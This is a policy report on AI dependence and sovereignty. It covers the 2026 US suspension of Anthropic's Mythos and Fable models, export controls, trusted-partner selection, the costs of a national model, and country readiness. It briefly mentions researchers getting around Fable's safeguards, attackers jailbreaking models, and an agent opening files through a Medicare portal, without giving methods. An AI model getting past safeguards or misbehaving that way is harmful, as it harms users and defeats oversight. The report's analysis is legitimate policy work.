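A company that uses a closed model over the internet can test how it behaves but cannot inspect the model itself. The developer may change the model or its filters at any time, so earlier test results may no longer apply. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep one version unchanged and continue testing it. But it doesn't know what the developer trained the model on, and it has to supply its own filters and monitoring.

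In both cases, the company decides what the model can reach. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model. A water utility can keep an agent away from the pumps without knowing why it misbehaves. Containment protects an organisation from the agents it runs, but much less from other people's, such as the one that opened files through Australia's Medicare portal.

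Smaller developers build their products on other companies' models, so they have similar problems. In July 2026, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It wanted American developers to keep access to foreign open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the letter cited a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of responding companies ran most of their work on open-weight models. The true share may be lower, because the association was lobbying and companies that rely on open models had the most reason to reply.

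### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not give details of the security concern.

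The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable public models could find the same software flaws. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Because the government did not publish the letter, outsiders cannot tell which concern mattered most.

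Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. The Biden administration had come close in January 2025, when it placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule before its main obligations took effect. The 2026 order went further than that rule by restricting the use of a running service whose weights never left Anthropic's control. Until then, the government had not generally treated foreign use of American online software as an export.

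On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (about 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day with an extra filter. When Anthropic announced this, it was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its other American and international partners.

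Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic promised more in its own announcement, including staff to work beside government testers, computing power for government research and early copies of its threat reports. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But Anthropic made no such promises to other governments in that announcement, so the dispute probably widened the US government's lead over its allies in knowledge of the models.

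### What a defender loses

The withdrawal of Fable in June was a mild test of dependence, because the model had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. An organisation that had relied on a model for a year would lose more, and the effects could continue after access was restored.

Suppose a bank changes its software 50 times a day. With a frontier model, its staff can check 60 changes a day for security flaws, and without it they can check 10. If the bank loses access to the model for 18 days, 720 changes go unchecked. When access returns, staff can check only 10 changes a day beyond the new ones, so they need 72 days to clear the backlog. A weaker fallback model that let them check 40 changes a day would reduce the backlog to 180 and the recovery to 18 days, though it would probably miss more flaws.

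A country cut off from the best models for defence may still face attacks that use models nearly as good, because attackers can jailbreak closed models or run open-weight ones. But Woodward and Rogoyski accept that basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, still account for most successful break-ins. Losing access to a frontier model therefore matters most to organisations that have already fixed the basics. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor country would almost certainly get more protection today by spending money on basic security than by spending it on training models.

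They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, to keep an open-weight model running at home as a fallback, and to have staff regularly practise switching to it. Using different countries is important because one government can restrict several suppliers. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. A foreign bank with two American suppliers could have lost the newest models from both. But a Chinese supplier may be unacceptable for critical systems in many countries, which leaves the open-weight fallback as the more practical protection.

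Customers may also need to know the nationality of their own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such controls might help a developer keep its American customers connected under a similar order, but foreign customers would still lose access.

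### Who counts as a trusted partner

When Mythos returned in stages, officials decided who got it first. Under the executive order of 2 June, the same can happen with any covered frontier model, because trusted partners can receive it before the public does.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that no public criteria decide who qualifies as a trusted partner. A power company therefore cannot tell whether it qualifies or what it would have to change. OpenAI had similar concerns about GPT-5.6, which it could at first release only to a few government-approved partners. It did not want this to become the long-term default. Sam Altman, its chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

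A short list of partners is reasonable because each partner adds accounts that an attacker could hijack, and officials may know from intelligence which operators most need help. Neither reason justifies keeping the selection criteria secret. The criteria that the Federation wants NIST to publish would be based on what an organisation does, and the government could still keep the partners' names private.

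Which criteria are chosen would matter as much as whether they are published. If a partner had to show that it could fix flaws quickly, the model would go to organisations able to use it, but many rural hospitals would fail the test. Those hospitals might have to rely on a larger partner to check their systems.

Foreign operators are in a weaker position because American officials help choose the partners. A second article in Tech Policy Press calls the result a de facto licensing regime for American models. The executive order created no mandatory licences, so the government's power to block a release came from export law. Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate standing guarantees, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Such guarantees would give allies more time to prepare, though a future administration might not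 honour them.

### Whether to build a national model

Woodward and Rogoyski argue mainly that most states cannot afford to train frontier models and should stop trying. They say these states should instead buy enough computing power to run existing models, give themselves legal power to audit those models, and train people to operate them. The table gives the rough costs from their August 2026 paper, a draft released without peer review.

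| Investment | What a state gets | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computers for running models | Open-weight or licensed models under national control | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Powers over data and audits | Legal authority to inspect AI systems in use | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |
| Adapted national models | Open-weight models adjusted for local languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model |
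| Testing and skilled staff | People who can judge, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The argument depends partly on how fast training costs are rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a run costs $1 billion in 2027, the equivalent run two years later would cost $5.8 billion at the slower rate and $12.3 billion at the faster one. A state that paid for one run would fall behind again unless it kept increasing its spending.

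The richest states are held back less by cost than by their dependence on American chips and expertise. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $40 billion. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia's state AI company plans to spend over $100 billion. The Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for their partnership with Washington. About 70% of the national AI projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

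The estimate for the cheaper alternative looks plausible. Kimi K3's developer recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips, which would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million at the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give for large clusters (about $30,000 to $50,000 a chip). Their budget would therefore buy roughly ten to a hundred such installations, before running costs. That is enough for sensitive government work in many countries.

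Legal power to audit may be less useful than it appears from the table. A developer has a strong reason to obey the EU because it wants European customers, but it could leave a small market if its rules were too demanding. Small states would have more influence if they wrote their rules together.

Satellite navigation is the strongest precedent for a larger national project. The United States deliberately made its civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its governments were American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski use this history to warn Washington that unreliable access leads to expensive duplication. But the duplication also meant that Europeans no longer have to depend on GPS.

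AI is a harder case because a model soon falls behind, while a navigation satellite can do the same job for years. But a group of states could aim lower than the frontier. If improved methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, the rate given earlier, matching a $1 billion model two years later would take an eighth of the computing power, costing about $125 million. The states would still have to import chips, but an export ban would not switch off those already installed, whereas it can cut off an online service within hours.

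Training a model would also teach public researchers how bad behaviour arises during training, which they cannot learn by running other people's models. It would also protect against companies no longer publishing good open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski are probably right about most individual states. But for the EU or a group of wealthy allies, a model two years behind the frontier looks like reasonable insurance, as long as it does not use up money needed for basic security.

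Europe's plans are large but would not match the frontier. They include four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each, for a total of at most about 500,000, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000. A group of British companies is using the country's Isambard-AI supercomputer to build an open-weight national model. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

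### China's division of work

China has advanced developers, but American controls limit its access to chips and models. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which many other countries would fall back on if they lost access to American models. The way China divides security work therefore affects users abroad.

In China, the state writes the rules. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China and other bodies issued on generative AI services in 2023, labels for AI-generated content in 2025, and human-like chat services and agents in 2026. Compliance Week notes that China published its checks on model releases in 2023, whereas the US government put its own together within a month in 2026.

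Companies and research institutes do much of the published technical work. Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud have each written guidance on securing AI systems or the computers that run them. The cybersecurity company Qi An Xin has proposed a security framework for models used in government. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance publishes a safety benchmark. In July 2026, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released the second version of a risk management framework.

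This shows who publishes rules and methods, but not who protects unreleased models in practice. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe no role for China's intelligence agencies in vetting developers' staff or guarding weights, and do not say who tests models with their safeguards removed. Zeng's own institute is one of the bodies they list.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* gives one participant's impression of unofficial U.S.-China talks. Chinese policymakers and companies mainly discussed American chip restrictions, the filing of models with regulators, content rules and human-like services. If that impression is accurate, Chinese officials may pay more attention to what models output to the public than to the risk of theft. Theft also matters less to a company that intends to publish its weights, because it has to keep them secret only until release.

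### How ready countries are

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh compared how well 24 countries had prepared to govern frontier AI. Their team checked public records for 130 facts about each country, such as whether the government has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The team used these facts to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, and described the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how often countries reached those tiers in each of the six dimensions.

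| Dimension | Share in the top two tiers | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International cooperation and training | 41% | Joining international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and exercises (7) |
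| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure by companies (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Limits on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Institutions have advanced most. About two-thirds of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for identifying risks, but only about 40% had stable arrangements for responding to emergencies and learning from them. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the other 11.

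Some of the differences come from the scoring rules. A country can reach the second tier for standards by publishing some, joining an international committee and having a plan for more. To reach the same tier for limits on deployment, its authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with good controls that it has never needed to use cannot qualify. Comparing countries on one indicator is therefore more reliable than comparing results across dimensions. The comparison has no overall scores or rankings, but it includes each country's result on each indicator, so a minister can still see where the country trails a neighbour.

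*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes an Australian survey in which 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats to Australia, including loss of control over a model and the misuse of open-weight models. Between 78% and 93% of them called current government measures inadequate. They estimated a 40% to 50% chance that AI would cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years by giving people dangerous abilities, such as building biological weapons. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs.

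The survey measured the judgement of people who study AI risks, who may be more worried about them than other officials or engineers. It did not measure how Australian agencies perform. But it found that although Australia had regulators for AI in medical devices and aviation, nobody was responsible for the risks of general-purpose models. The survey called for a national institute that could test models itself.

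### Routes to catching up

A country with only a few specialists can learn from other governments' institutes how to design tests and interpret the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links bodies from several countries, which tested agents together in 2025 and published shared principles for automated tests in February 2026. UK AISI and CAISI also had an agreement to share research and testing, according to Transformer. But an alliance cannot give a country access to a model that the developer or the developer's government withholds, as Britain found in September.

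China is building a separate group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to promote safe and beneficial AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it. A country that joined both groups might learn from both, but American partners could become less willing to share sensitive results with it.

A country can practise on open-weight models without anyone's permission. It can remove the safeguards, run agents in isolation and repeat tests as often as it likes, though the best of these models trail closed ones by several months on cyber tasks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of open models, but this is true only of copies users already hold. The US government reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing them. Woodward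 and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights domestically and keep enough computers to run them.

A bank or hospital that needs to know whether its own AI system is safe can find out most quickly by hiring an outside evaluator, and it may never need a permanent testing team. The evaluator still depends on the developer for deep access to a closed model. A draft American bill described by Transformer could eventually make this easier. It would require frontier developers to have an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Foreign customers would benefit only if the auditor's findings became public.

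Hiring an evaluator gets a country quick answers, but the evaluator takes most of the skill away when the contract ends. Joint tests and practice on open-weight models take longer but leave the country with trained staff. A government that hires an evaluator can keep some of the skill by requiring its own staff to help run the tests.
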